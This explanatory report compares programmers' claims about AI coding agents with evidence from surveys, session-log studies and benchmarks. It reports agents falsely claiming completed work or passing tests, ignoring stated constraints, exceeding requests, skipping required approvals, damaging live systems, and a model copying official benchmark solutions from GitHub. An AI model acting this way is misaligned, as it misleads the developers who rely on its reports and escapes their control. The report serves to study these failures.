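# Failures that programmers report in AI coding assistants, and how those reports compare with formal tests

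## What are AI coding assistants, and what kinds of claims do their users make?

An AI coding assistant is a tool that writes or changes code for a programmer. It relies on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and code to continue the text it is given. Early assistants completed the line a programmer was typing or answered questions in a chat window. Newer ones, called coding agents, edit files, run commands and work through many steps by themselves. Widely used agents include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot. Their use has grown quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did.

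Programmers who use AI coding assistants every day make strong claims about them. They say that agents report unfinished work as done, that agents ignore instructions, that a tool got worse last month, or that it doubles their speed. Most of these claims come from experience rather than controlled studies, and some are probably right. To tell which, readers need to know roughly how the tools work and exactly what each claim means.

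### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own turns text into text, so it cannot open a file or start a program. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a goal. The software that supplies the loop and the tools is called the harness. It also includes the standing instructions, memory handling and default settings that turn a model into a product.

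*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, an agent written for teaching and research, whose loop takes up only 18 lines of code. On each pass, the harness sends the model one long text: a system prompt (the standing instructions), the task, and a record of everything the agent has done so far. The model replies with a single request, which may be to list files, read a file, search for a phrase, run the project's tests, or finish. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record, and sends the whole text again. Much of the agent's behavior depends on the wording of the system prompt. After Ark proposed changes to files it had never read, Valente added a rule that it must read every file before changing it.

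Commercial agents follow the same cycle with more tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent may then run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and rerun the tests. Depending on the settings, the harness asks the user's permission before each edit or command, or lets an automatic filter do most of the screening. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) identifies four parts in all six coding agents it examines: a loop, tools, management of what the model sees, and control over what it may do. It excludes plain code completion, which suggests the next lines without keeping track of a task.

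When a coding assistant finishes, it gives the user a written report. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that every turn in Codex ends with a message from the model, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and that the harness treats this message as the sign that the work is complete. The loop he describes stops when the model writes a message instead of another tool request, and no step in it checks the message against the files.

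The model also retains no information between requests, so the harness must resend the record each time. The record must fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Harnesses then replace the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file that the harness loads in every session.

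### What the user is really judging

A programmer who complains that "the model" botched a job is usually judging both the model and its harness, the software that connects it to tools and manages what it sees. The model generally matters most. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the scores of twelve models in one harness differed by up to 16.8 percentage points, while those of one model in five harnesses differed by up to 4.9. But those figures come mostly from single runs, and the harness can make a much larger difference. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model and tasks fixed and changed how the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. With a context window of only 20,480 tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write), complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Users have noticed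 such effects too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a wave of complaints in 2026 to a lower default effort setting, a caching bug and a line in the system prompt, none of which changed the model itself.

In their own experiment, Liu and Han ran seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent on bug fixes from real software projects, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning with the same harness. There were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with another. The most likely interpretation of both studies is that the harness matters a lot when the context window is tight or the harness suits a particular model badly,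 but matters little on average among mature products.

Many models also have an adjustable reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works through a problem before it answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports each score for a combination of model, effort setting and tool. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% at "xhigh" effort in Claude Code, and Kimi K3 scored 97.5% at "max" effort in mini-SWE-agent. Because the effort settings and tools also differ, the 1.9-point gap cannot be attributed to the models alone.

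Users' own requests can contribute to the failures they report. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 recorded sessions for moments when a user objected to what an agent had done. In 44% of the episodes where the agent had misread the user's intent, the request had left out something that mattered. For instance, one developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages, but the agent took the request to mean endless scrolling. An automated judge assigned these causes and matched human experts on 72% of a sample, so the 44% is a rough figure. Problems also tended to persist across sessions in the same repository (the store of a project's code), which suggests that some codebases, or their owners' habits, are harder for agents to work with.

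All of this changes often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open-source harnesses, and shows one update that installed without any action by the user. Two programmers who name the same tool may therefore be describing different versions of it, and so may one programmer at different times in the same week.

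### The forms of evidence

Six forms of evidence bear on what users claim.

- A practitioner report is a claim about a tool that rests on someone's own use of it, as when Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* asserts from the writer's experience that AIs often oversell their work.
- A survey puts the same questions to many users, as Wu and colleagues did with 203 developers in August and September 2026.
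- A log study analyses recorded sessions between real users and an assistant, as Tang and colleagues did.
- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, run on many models; SWE-Bench Pro, for example, hands agents tasks from real projects and grades the resulting code with hidden tests.
- In a randomised trial, chance decides which tasks or people get the tool, so that only luck and the tool separate the groups.
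- In a company investigation, a vendor searches its own code changes, settings and records for the source of a complaint.

Benchmarks and randomised trials are formal tests, in which a stated procedure sets the cases, the outcome measure and the comparison. They are easier to check than a programmer's recollection, but they can still be wrong. Dan and colleagues reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, by then a widely used benchmark, and repaired or removed 480. Some tests checked for behaviour that was not in the instructions, so an agent could fail with a reasonable solution.

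Surveys, by contrast, can be out of date. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 user surveys published from 2023 to 2025. ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot were the dominant tools in those surveys, and there was notably little analysis of agents. A statistic about "AI coding assistants" from those years may well describe tools other than agents.

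### Five kinds of claim

*Selecting Empirical Methods for Software Engineering Research*, by Easterbrook, Singer and colleagues, sorts research questions by type, because different types need different methods. The types include questions about existence, frequency, comparison and cause, and programmers' claims about AI coding assistants can be sorted the same way. The paper has no separate category for change, but users complain about changes in the assistants regularly enough to justify adding one.

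| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: "it can do this" | "The agent can move our tests to a new framework." | One well-documented case |
| Frequency: "it often does this" | "It often says the tests pass when it never ran them." | A count of failures and of all the uses among which they occurred |
| Comparison: "tool A does it more than B" | "Tool A edits unrelated files more than tool B." | The same tasks in both tools, with repeated runs |
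| Change: "it got worse" | "It has written sloppier code since the last update." | The same tasks before and after, scored the same way |
| Cause: "it does this because of its training" | "It deletes failing tests because training rewarded passing ones." | A change in the suspected cause while everything else stays fixed |

One well-documented case is enough to prove an existence claim, because anything that has happened once can happen. The documentation has to show what the agent did as well as the code it produced. During the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the official solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it had "solved". With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Anyone who saw only the finished code would have concluded that the model could work out all 351 fixes. One case cannot prove the opposite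 claim, because a single failed attempt does not show that a tool is unable to do something.

An individual case can at best show how many failures a programmer saw. Working out how often they happen also requires the number of times the programmer used the tool, which programmers usually don't remember. Five false reports of success would mean a bad tool if they came from 20 tasks, but a rather good one if they came from 2,000. Larger studies don't always provide the right total either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said that they often met agents that claimed completion while parts were missing or broken, but this doesn't show the share of tasks in which it happened. Tang and colleagues worked from logs, but they could count only the failures that users objected to in the conversation, so they missed those that users fixed without comment.

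When one agent solves a hard task and another fails, the difference may be due to chance. At Liu and Han's 13% rate of disagreement between runs, two runs of the same agent on ten tasks of that difficulty would differ on at least one task about three times in four. Even in a planned test, Liu and Han estimate, 45 tasks would reveal a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, and detecting a difference of 5 points four times in five would take about 445 tasks.

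Users who say an assistant has changed are comparing it with a past version that may no longer be available. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested for change by hosting a model on their own server, so that it could not change, and installing 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code. They ran 50 tasks twice on each release, for 3,500 runs in all. The share of solved tasks did not improve significantly, while the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Users of closed commercial agents can seldom repeat such a test, so they are left comparing a bad session today with their memory of better ones, which probably involved different tasks.

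Claims about causes are the hardest to establish. A programmer who gets weak results from the model Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode may blame the model, or training that taught it to give up early. But with the same model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. Liu and Han found that this deficit was associated with replies cut off at a length limit, which OpenCode does not continue. Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that users regularly notice a decline after a harness update and consistently blame the model. Showing that training is the cause would require comparing models that differ in that part of their training and in little else, which few people outside the laboratories can do. A transcript shows what an agent did, but several explanations usually fit it equally well.

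### Why the gap matters

People act on claims about how often tools fail and which ones are better, though they have evidence only that failures happen. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 73% of developers matched the model to the difficulty of the task, and only 27% usually kept a tool's default model. Choosing a model this way assumes a comparison between models. Dan and colleagues note that practitioners also pick models and harnesses by benchmark scores. About 64% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without a close look. That is reasonable only if harmful actions are rare, which is a claim about frequency. When the damage is severe, knowing that a failure can happen may be enough to make a decision. One documented case of an agent wiping live data is reason enough to restrict its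 access, however rare such cases are.

The laboratories that build the models have to judge the same mixture of evidence when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 draws on experience with earlier models and on pre-deployment alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its makers intend. Redwood Research's post draws on one person's daily use to dispute the belief, which it attributes especially to employees of AI companies, that current systems are well aligned. A laboratory that dismisses such a report as anecdote may miss a fault that its tests did not cover, but one that treats "often" as a measured rate may spend months on a problem that is rare, or that lies in the harness and requires no new training.

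## How do programmers come to believe something about a tool?

Programmers base their views about software mostly on their own work and much less on research. For *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (2016), Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird sent 16 claims about software development to about 2,500 people at Microsoft, and 564 replied. Data could in principle confirm or refute most of the claims, such as the claim that the choice of programming language affects the number of defects. The researchers asked each respondent what had shaped their opinion on the two claims they felt most strongly about. Respondents chose personal experience 1,033 times, peers 674 times, mentors or managers 499 times and research papers 257 times.

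The survey predates AI coding assistants, but programmers probably rely on experience even more with these tools, because a study takes months and the tools change every week.

### How well such beliefs match the records

Devanbu and colleagues then used the records of two large Microsoft projects to check the disputed claim that teams spread over several locations write code as good as that of teams in one place. Members of the first project, an operating system, mostly disagreed with the claim, while members of the second, a web service, mostly agreed. Each project had around 8,000 developers in dozens of cities, so both groups had seen plenty of distributed work. The researchers counted bug fixes in roughly 400,000 files per project and allowed for file size, the number of changes and developers, and how far one person dominated the file. Location made almost no difference to the number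 of bug fixes in either project, with an effect less than a fifth of what statisticians conventionally call small. The operating system had started at a single site, and the researchers suggest that its developers may have trusted the way of working they knew.

In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, Shrikanth and Menzies (2020) compared ten beliefs about where bugs occur with more than 300,000 changes in 37 open-source projects. They measured how strongly each supposed warning sign correlated with bugs fixed in the six months after a release. The data strongly supported only two of the beliefs. The most popular belief was that files with a complex history of changes tend to be buggy. 76% of practitioners agreed with it, but its median correlation was only 0.46. Only 30% agreed that files are more bug-prone when their main owners contributed fewer of the lines,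 yet that belief had a median correlation of 0.63.

The other eight beliefs had some support. Large effects appeared in some releases and disappeared in later ones, and support weakened more often than it grew as projects aged. A developer could therefore learn something true from one release and apply it to later work where it no longer held. Lessons about coding agents probably become outdated even faster.

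*Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2021) tested five older beliefs using data from 1,356 developers, who had each written the same ten small programs in training courses between 1995 and 2006. The data supported one belief, that early attention to quality saves rework later. Another was that object-oriented languages, which bundle data with the code that acts on it, reduce errors. Programs in C# and Visual Basic had fewer defects than programs in C, which is not object-oriented, but programs in Java had about as many as those in C, and programs in C++ had more. A programmer who had worked only in C and C# would have seen the belief confirmed repeatedly.

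Support for only three of the fifteen beliefs is a poor result, but it doesn't show how often programmers are right in general, because the researchers chose beliefs that their data could measure and set their own thresholds for support. Programmers also get important things right. Those surveyed at Microsoft agreed most with the claim that code review improves quality, which decades of research support. They agreed least with the claim that fixing a defect is riskier than adding a feature, although the evidence for that is also strong. One possible reason is that reviewers see the bugs they catch immediately, whereas a bug introduced by a fix may surface weeks later and look like a new problem.

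### What users notice and remember

A public claim about a coding assistant usually starts with one programmer's experience of using it. Programmers notice when an agent deletes a file or breaks the build because it interrupts their work. If the agent duplicates an existing function or leaves out a security check, the code still runs and the programmer may not notice anything wrong. Failures that interrupt work are therefore overrepresented among the failures programmers notice.

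Memory exaggerates in the same direction. Devanbu and colleagues point out that people remember striking or upsetting events better than frequent ones. They imagine a developer who once struggled to repair a colleague's bad bug fix and concludes that bug fixes are risky, having forgotten or never noticed the many that caused no trouble. Good experiences can also distort judgment. If an agent finds in five minutes a bug that a team had hunted for two days, the team will remember that longer than forty routine edits, and the tool will seem better than it usually is.

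### How expectations change the verdict

People who expect an AI system to help tend to conclude that it did. In the experiments of *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants solved word puzzles with a sham system described as adaptive AI. Afterwards they believed it had improved their performance, although the experiments found no effect on their results. In *AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), 64 people did a letter-recognition task with another sham system, and about half were told it would make them worse. Both groups still expected to do better with it, and they did in fact do slightly better, apparently because they took in information faster. The effect of such expectations is to make a new tool look more helpful than it is, but its size over an afternoon of programming is unknown, because none of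 these 64 people had a background in computer science and each trial took seconds.

People's expectations can rise over months, leading them to judge a tool more harshly even if it hasn't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and choose a winner, call a tie or say that both answers are bad. They kept only pairs of models that stayed unchanged from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote.

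Yet when voters in 2024 did pick a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. Their judgments of whether an answer was good enough shifted even though their side-by-side comparisons remained stable. A programmer who recalls how well an agent worked last spring is making the first kind of judgment, so a tool that hasn't changed can seem to have got worse. The votes covered general chat as well as code, and they cannot show whether people had raised their standards or were reading more closely. Prompts may also have become harder in ways the data did not capture, although controls for their language, content and difficulty hardly changed the trend.

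Expectations do not always distort judgment. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. A label saying that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on the ratings, but one saying that the author was junior lowered the ratings of the code's quality, readability and security. Nearly all the engineers used AI to write code themselves, which may be why they did not rate AI-labeled code lower, and some may have missed the AI label.

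### How users explain what happened

After a failure, users often blame the model or themselves. Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that users blame the model for declines that follow an update to the harness. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 76 developers on short programming tasks and found that those with AI assistants often blamed problems on their own shortcomings, such as an unclear prompt, even when the tool was at fault. Most participants came from university courses, so senior engineers may blame themselves less. When users wrongly blame the model, they report a real failure but give the wrong cause. They may not report a failure at all if they think their prompt caused it.

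Even a real pattern can suggest the wrong cause. Devanbu and colleagues cite an earlier Microsoft study in which programs not written mainly in one building had 15% more defects. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the number of developers. An engineer who correctly noticed that distributed code broke more often would have been wrong to blame the distribution itself. Users of coding assistants can make the same mistake if, for example, they save the hardest bugs for the tool they consider strongest, find that it fails more, and conclude that it is worse.

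Programmers can easily overlook chance as an explanation for a tool's failure. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research in which users of an information-finding assistant commonly expected it to follow fixed rules. Anyone who expects this of an agent will look for a reason behind every failure.

If an agent always has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task, regardless of earlier results, the chance that three particular tasks all fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or one in 125. But 100 tasks contain 98 overlapping sets of three consecutive tasks, so the chance of at least three failures in a row somewhere among them is about 47%. Out of 1,000 users who each ran 100 tasks, about 470 would see such a streak, and any of them might think the agent had got worse. Streaks are probably more common in practice, since Tang and colleagues found that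 problems tend to persist within a repository.

The same arithmetic makes useless remedies look effective. If a user of this agent adds "be careful" to the prompt after a failure and tries again, the second attempt will succeed four times in five even if the words have no effect. A user who then tells colleagues that adding the phrase "fixed it" is accurately describing what happened, but doesn't know whether the second attempt would have succeeded without it.

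### What gets posted and repeated

Programmers post about few of their sessions with AI coding tools. *It would work for me too* (2022) reports interviews with 17 developers who read or wrote about these tools online. They found posting slow and sometimes intimidating, and one stayed up until about seven in the morning to prepare a video about GitHub Copilot. People are unlikely to put that much work into describing an ordinary session, so posts probably overrepresent very good and very bad ones. The interviewees also complained that posts left out the writer's settings and project details, which made the results hard to reproduce. This can lead readers to reject true claims as well as accept false ones, and some interviewees regarded uses they could not confirm themselves as misinformation.

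Readers of such posts see the failures but not the total number of sessions. Suppose people run one million agent sessions a day, and a failure such as wiping a folder happens once in 100,000 sessions. If every victim posted, forums would get ten new stories a day, even though a programmer who runs 2,500 sessions a year would experience the failure only once in 40 years on average.

Ten stories a day could also come from a far more common failure. If it happened in one session in 100, there would be 10,000 cases a day, and ten posts would appear if one affected programmer in 1,000 wrote about it. The forum would look the same in both cases, though the failure rates differ by a factor of a thousand. Complaint counts can also mislead when comparing two tools, because a tool with ten times as many sessions will attract about ten times as many stories at the same failure rate.

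Repetition makes a story look better supported than it is. Several developers in *It would work for me too* treated votes, replies and shares as signs that others had checked a piece of code. Some people who upvote an answer to a programming question may have run the code, but an upvote on a complaint about an agent may mean only that the reader enjoyed it or once had trouble with the same tool.

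Repetition can also make a claim sound more certain and more general than the original experience justified. One interviewee read that the completion tool Tabnine had written 20 to 30% of the code in a file, expected it to automate much of the work, found that it mostly finished lines, and gave up on it. The figure may have been true of that file. Within teams, repeated claims can become rules. *Folklore in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes a developer whose team had a myth that nobody should touch code by a colleague of fifteen years, because it was "basically perfect". It also records the belief that "AI will solve everything", which encouraged teams to automate without considering the problem at hand.

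### When experience deserves trust

Experience can still be useful. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when an experienced person's quick judgment is likely to be right. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them.

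Fire commanders can often sense that a building is about to collapse, and experienced nurses in one study recognised infections in newborns before the blood tests came back. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do much worse, because their work gives them few reliable cues. People also need good feedback to learn the cues. Professionals become overconfident when feedback on their errors is, in Kahneman and Klein's words, "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

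According to the paper, confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right, because people cannot tell from the inside whether a hunch comes from skill or from a misleading shortcut. The paper also describes expertise as uneven within a profession. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much weaker at detecting fraud. Similarly, a senior engineer can be very reliable about what an agent did today but unreliable about whether it has saved the team time this year. Programmers' claims are therefore better judged by the feedback they rest on than by the experience of the person making them.

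Coding only partly meets the conditions for learning to judge a tool from experience. Programmers get a lot of practice, and a compiler or test run often shows within seconds that something is wrong. But the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another, and a new release may change how the agent behaves before users have learned what to expect.

Some beliefs also keep people from getting the feedback that could correct them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid, but was infecting them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. Similarly, a programmer who decides that an agent cannot handle database changes will stop asking for them, and so will not find out if the next version can.

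The conditions imply that programmers' reports should be reliable when the programmer can see the event and check it quickly. Reports should be unreliable when the result arrives months later, or when the claim depends on what would have happened otherwise.

| Claim | What the programmer has to go on | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "It said the tests passed, but it never ran them." | The session record, within minutes | Reliable as a report that it happened |
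| "It broke a rule I had given it." | The rule and the edit, side by side | Reliable if the rule was clear |
| "It does this all the time." | Memory of striking cases, with no count of the rest | Too high for loud failures, too low for silent ones |
| "This answer is better than that one." | Both answers to the same request | Fairly reliable for that request, less so for the tools in general |
| "It got worse last month." | Memory of different tasks, judged by an older standard | Weak from one user, stronger if many independent users date the change alike |
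| "This line in the prompt fixed it." | One failure followed by one success | Unreliable, with too much credit for the remedy |
| "It makes me faster." | A guess at how long the work would have taken without it | Unreliable, and probably too favorable |
| "Its code is easy to maintain and secure." | Problems that may surface months later, with many possible causes | Unreliable, with faults missed at first |

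These predictions could be wrong. Session logs might show that agents rarely do what users report, and timed trials might show no gap between how fast programmers think they worked and how fast they did. If so, the quality of the feedback would be a poor guide to which claims to believe.

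## Which failures do practitioners report, and how common are they in records of real work?

Lists of coding assistants' failures include similar problems but rank them differently because they draw on different sources. Researchers who built apps noticed errors that the agent's code concealed. Reviewers complained about unhelpful suggestions, and bug reports were more often about failed connections and broken settings than about the model itself. None of these lists shows how often a failure happens. Records of real sessions give a better estimate, but they miss failures that nobody complained about.

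### Lists from building, reviewing and reporting

DAPLab at Columbia University based its January 2026 list of nine failure patterns on more than 15 applications that its researchers built with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit). They used "vibe coding", which means describing what a program should do and leaving the code to the agent. They recorded every failure, from small display bugs to crashes, and sorted the hundreds they collected. The patterns are screens that don't match the request, failure to keep track of what the user has done in the app, wrong business rules, database mistakes, failed connections to outside services, security holes, duplicated code, poor awareness of the wider project, and errors that the app doesn't report to its user.

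Several of these failures are hard to see. In one example, a shop should take 10% off any order above $40, but the agent's code takes 10% off individual items above $40. The shop runs normally but charges the wrong price. In another, the agent makes up a key for an outside service rather than asking for a real one. The request fails, and the app shows a stock sentence instead of a summary of a diary entry.

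DAPLab also marks which patterns appeared in which tools, but doesn't report the number of attempts. Its list is therefore evidence that these failures happen, but not of how often. The researchers chose the apps and deliberately tested the features that matter most, so someone with simpler projects might see few of the nine patterns. The list is very useful for checking an app before trusting it.

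Reviews come from a wider range of users. *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants* (2025) examines 361 reviews from the extension marketplace of Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Lyu, Yang and colleagues drew them at random from 5,259 reviews of at least ten words, covering 32 assistants with many installations or reviews. Two researchers labelled every topic in each review and noted whether the reviewer liked or disliked that aspect of the assistant.

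Unhelpful suggestions drew the most complaints (17), followed by ethical objections (15), such as having to pay for a model trained on one's own public code, and bugs in the extension itself (12). But productivity came up 83 times, and 90% of those mentions were favorable. Lyu and colleagues collected their list of extensions in November 2024, when most assistants completed lines or answered questions in a chat window, so users had little reason to complain that an agent broke a rule halfway through a long task or said it had run tests when it hadn't.

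*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, by Zhang, Dai and colleagues, examines closed bug reports for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The researchers started with 6,051 reports, removed duplicates, obsolete reports, tests and users' own mistakes, and read the remaining 3,864 by hand. About 67% of these concerned a function that did not work. They traced 21% to connections with other services, 16% to configuration and setup, and only 10% to the behavior of the AI. The 385 reports traced to the AI's behavior include 145 about ignored instructions and 122 about incorrect output.

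Zhang and colleagues counted an ordinary model mistake as a bug only if the tool made it consistently, and they note that users rarely report such mistakes on a bug tracker. They also excluded every report that was still open. The 10% is therefore not a measure of how much of users' trouble comes from the model, though the figures do show that ordinary software faults in the harness cause a great deal of it.

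### What 20,574 sessions contain

In the largest study of failures in recorded work, Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. All come from developers who saved their logs in public repositories or agreed to public logging, so early adopters are overrepresented and company code is mostly absent.

There were too many sessions for people to read closely, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4. The model read each session as a whole, because an objection may make sense only alongside an earlier instruction. Each time a developer objected to what the agent had done, the model wrote a short record with quotations. This produced 29,896 records, many of them wrong. Some contained criticisms that the developer had never made. Others listed a step as skipped when the agent may have carried it out without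 it appearing in the log. In a second pass, the model checked each record against its quotations, which left 16,118 records.

Two experts then read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% to be genuine. They also checked 30 sessions for missed cases and scored coverage at 1.77 out of 2 on average. When the researchers repeated the procedure on 500 sessions using Claude Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.4, Claude found 362 breakdowns, compared with GPT-5.4's 340. The total is meant to count only visible objections, and these results make it fairly reliable for that purpose.

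The researchers sorted the breakdowns into seven forms. A breakdown can take more than one form, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Form | An example | All | In an editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | Turned a minimal change to one database column into a full migration | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
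| Misreported its own work | Declared ten of ten tasks complete, after which the feature failed for lack of a database column | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | Added a test that expected 1961 where the function correctly gave 1936 | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | Said the files behind a build error did not exist in the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | Changed a slide's format when the developer had only asked why it was in landscape | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
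| Botched a command | Joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's terminal did not accept | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Programmers who complain that agents ignore instructions, or say that work is done when it isn't, are describing two of the three most common kinds of visible breakdown. The two often occur together. In 28% of the cases where an agent misreported its work, it claimed to have met a developer's condition that it had visibly not met. Some of the broken constraints concerned how the agent interacted with the developer more than the code. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval that the developer required, even after several reminders.

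The ranking probably overstates how common broken constraints are and understates how common faulty code is, because developers tend to object to an ignored instruction but may fix a small bug without comment. It also omits faults that nobody noticed, including most of the concealed errors on DAPLab's list. The 17.8% therefore does not measure how much agent-written code is wrong.

### From shares to rates

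All the percentages in the table are shares of breakdowns, not sessions. Agents misreporting their work made up 22.6% of breakdowns, or about 3,640. Even if each had occurred in a different session, they would affect no more than 18% of the 20,574 sessions. By the same calculation, broken constraints would affect at most 30%. The true figures for visible breakdowns are lower, because some sessions contain several.

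Another of Tang and colleagues' results allows a rough estimate of how many sessions contained at least one breakdown of any kind, meaning a moment where the agent visibly departed from what the developer asked for or wanted. After a session with a breakdown, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. If the share of sessions with a breakdown, s, stays steady from one session to the next, then s = 0.519s + 0.336(1 − s), which gives s = 0.41, or about four sessions in ten.

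Estimates of how common a failure is depend heavily on how serious it must be to count. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of overstated success in 1.8% of a set of public sessions and 0.1% of sessions from Transluce's own work. The 18% ceiling covers every misreport that a developer objected to, including minor ones such as saying "fixed" too early. Programmers who disagree about whether agents misreport their work "often" or "hardly ever" may have seen the same behaviour but differ in how serious a misreport must be before they count it.

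In 90.5% of breakdowns, the developer lost time or trust but the project was not harmed. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build, and 11 breakdowns (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. The automated judge's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample, so the division between these groups is imprecise.

Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of the visibly resolved breakdowns needed the developer to push back, while agents corrected only 3% by themselves. They conclude that the low level of damage depends on developers keeping watch. That may well be true, but the figures are weak evidence for it. Only 9.3% of breakdowns had a visible resolution. A breakdown also enters the data only when a developer objects, so mistakes that an agent fixes before the developer speaks are usually not counted. The 3% is therefore a poor measure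 of how often agents catch their own errors.

Editor and command-line sessions went wrong in different ways. On the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks, broken constraints made up half of the breakdowns. Faulty code was nearly three times as prominent in editor sessions as on the command line. Of the damage that command-line agents caused, 7.8% reached systems outside the project, such as a live service, compared with 1.6% for editor agents. Editor sessions had more breakdowns per user message, at 0.132 compared with 0.051 on the command line. These differences don't show that one way of working is better, because the two groups used different agents for different tasks.

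Breakdowns fell by roughly 0.8 per 100 messages each month between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken constraints and misreports grew as a share of the total over the same period, but they may still have become less frequent because the total shrank. For example, if breakdowns halve from 12 to 6 per 100 messages while the share of misreports rises from 20% to 25%, misreports fall from 2.4 to 1.5 per 100 messages. The trend suggests that agents improved faster at writing correct code than at following rules and reporting accurately. Models, tools and the mix of users all changed during those months, so it is unclear from the logs which change was responsible.

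### How much of the agents' work people keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured two signs of trouble, complaints and discarded code, in almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed a free tool that records each session and links it to the commit, the set of changes that the developer finally saved to the project. The researchers replayed every edit to see whether each line an agent wrote was still there at the end. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from the first release of this collection, so the two studies are not independent.

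Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit. Agents rewrote some of the rest, but people chose not to keep most of it. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand to see whether the code had only been moved or changed, and in 92 of them it was completely gone.

Developers sometimes discard code that hasn't failed, for example when they ask for two versions to compare or change plans after seeing a result. But the 59.4% figure could also overstate how useful agents are, because the tool never saves a session when someone gives up on the agent's work entirely and commits nothing. Some of the worst sessions are therefore missing, which affects every figure in the collection. An automated judge gave the recorded sessions an average of 73 out of 100 for success. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if developers had abandoned a fifth of all sessions and those sessions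 scored zero, the average would fall to 59.

The survival rate rose from 44.3% in the first release of the data, in April 2026, to 59.4% by September. Better agents may explain part of the rise. But the number of repositories also more than tripled over that period, and the share of sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%, so the two figures cover different mixes of users and tools.

Users interrupted Claude Code or pushed back after 50.2% of prompts. Interruptions accounted for 4.5 percentage points, and the rest were messages that corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. The agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns.

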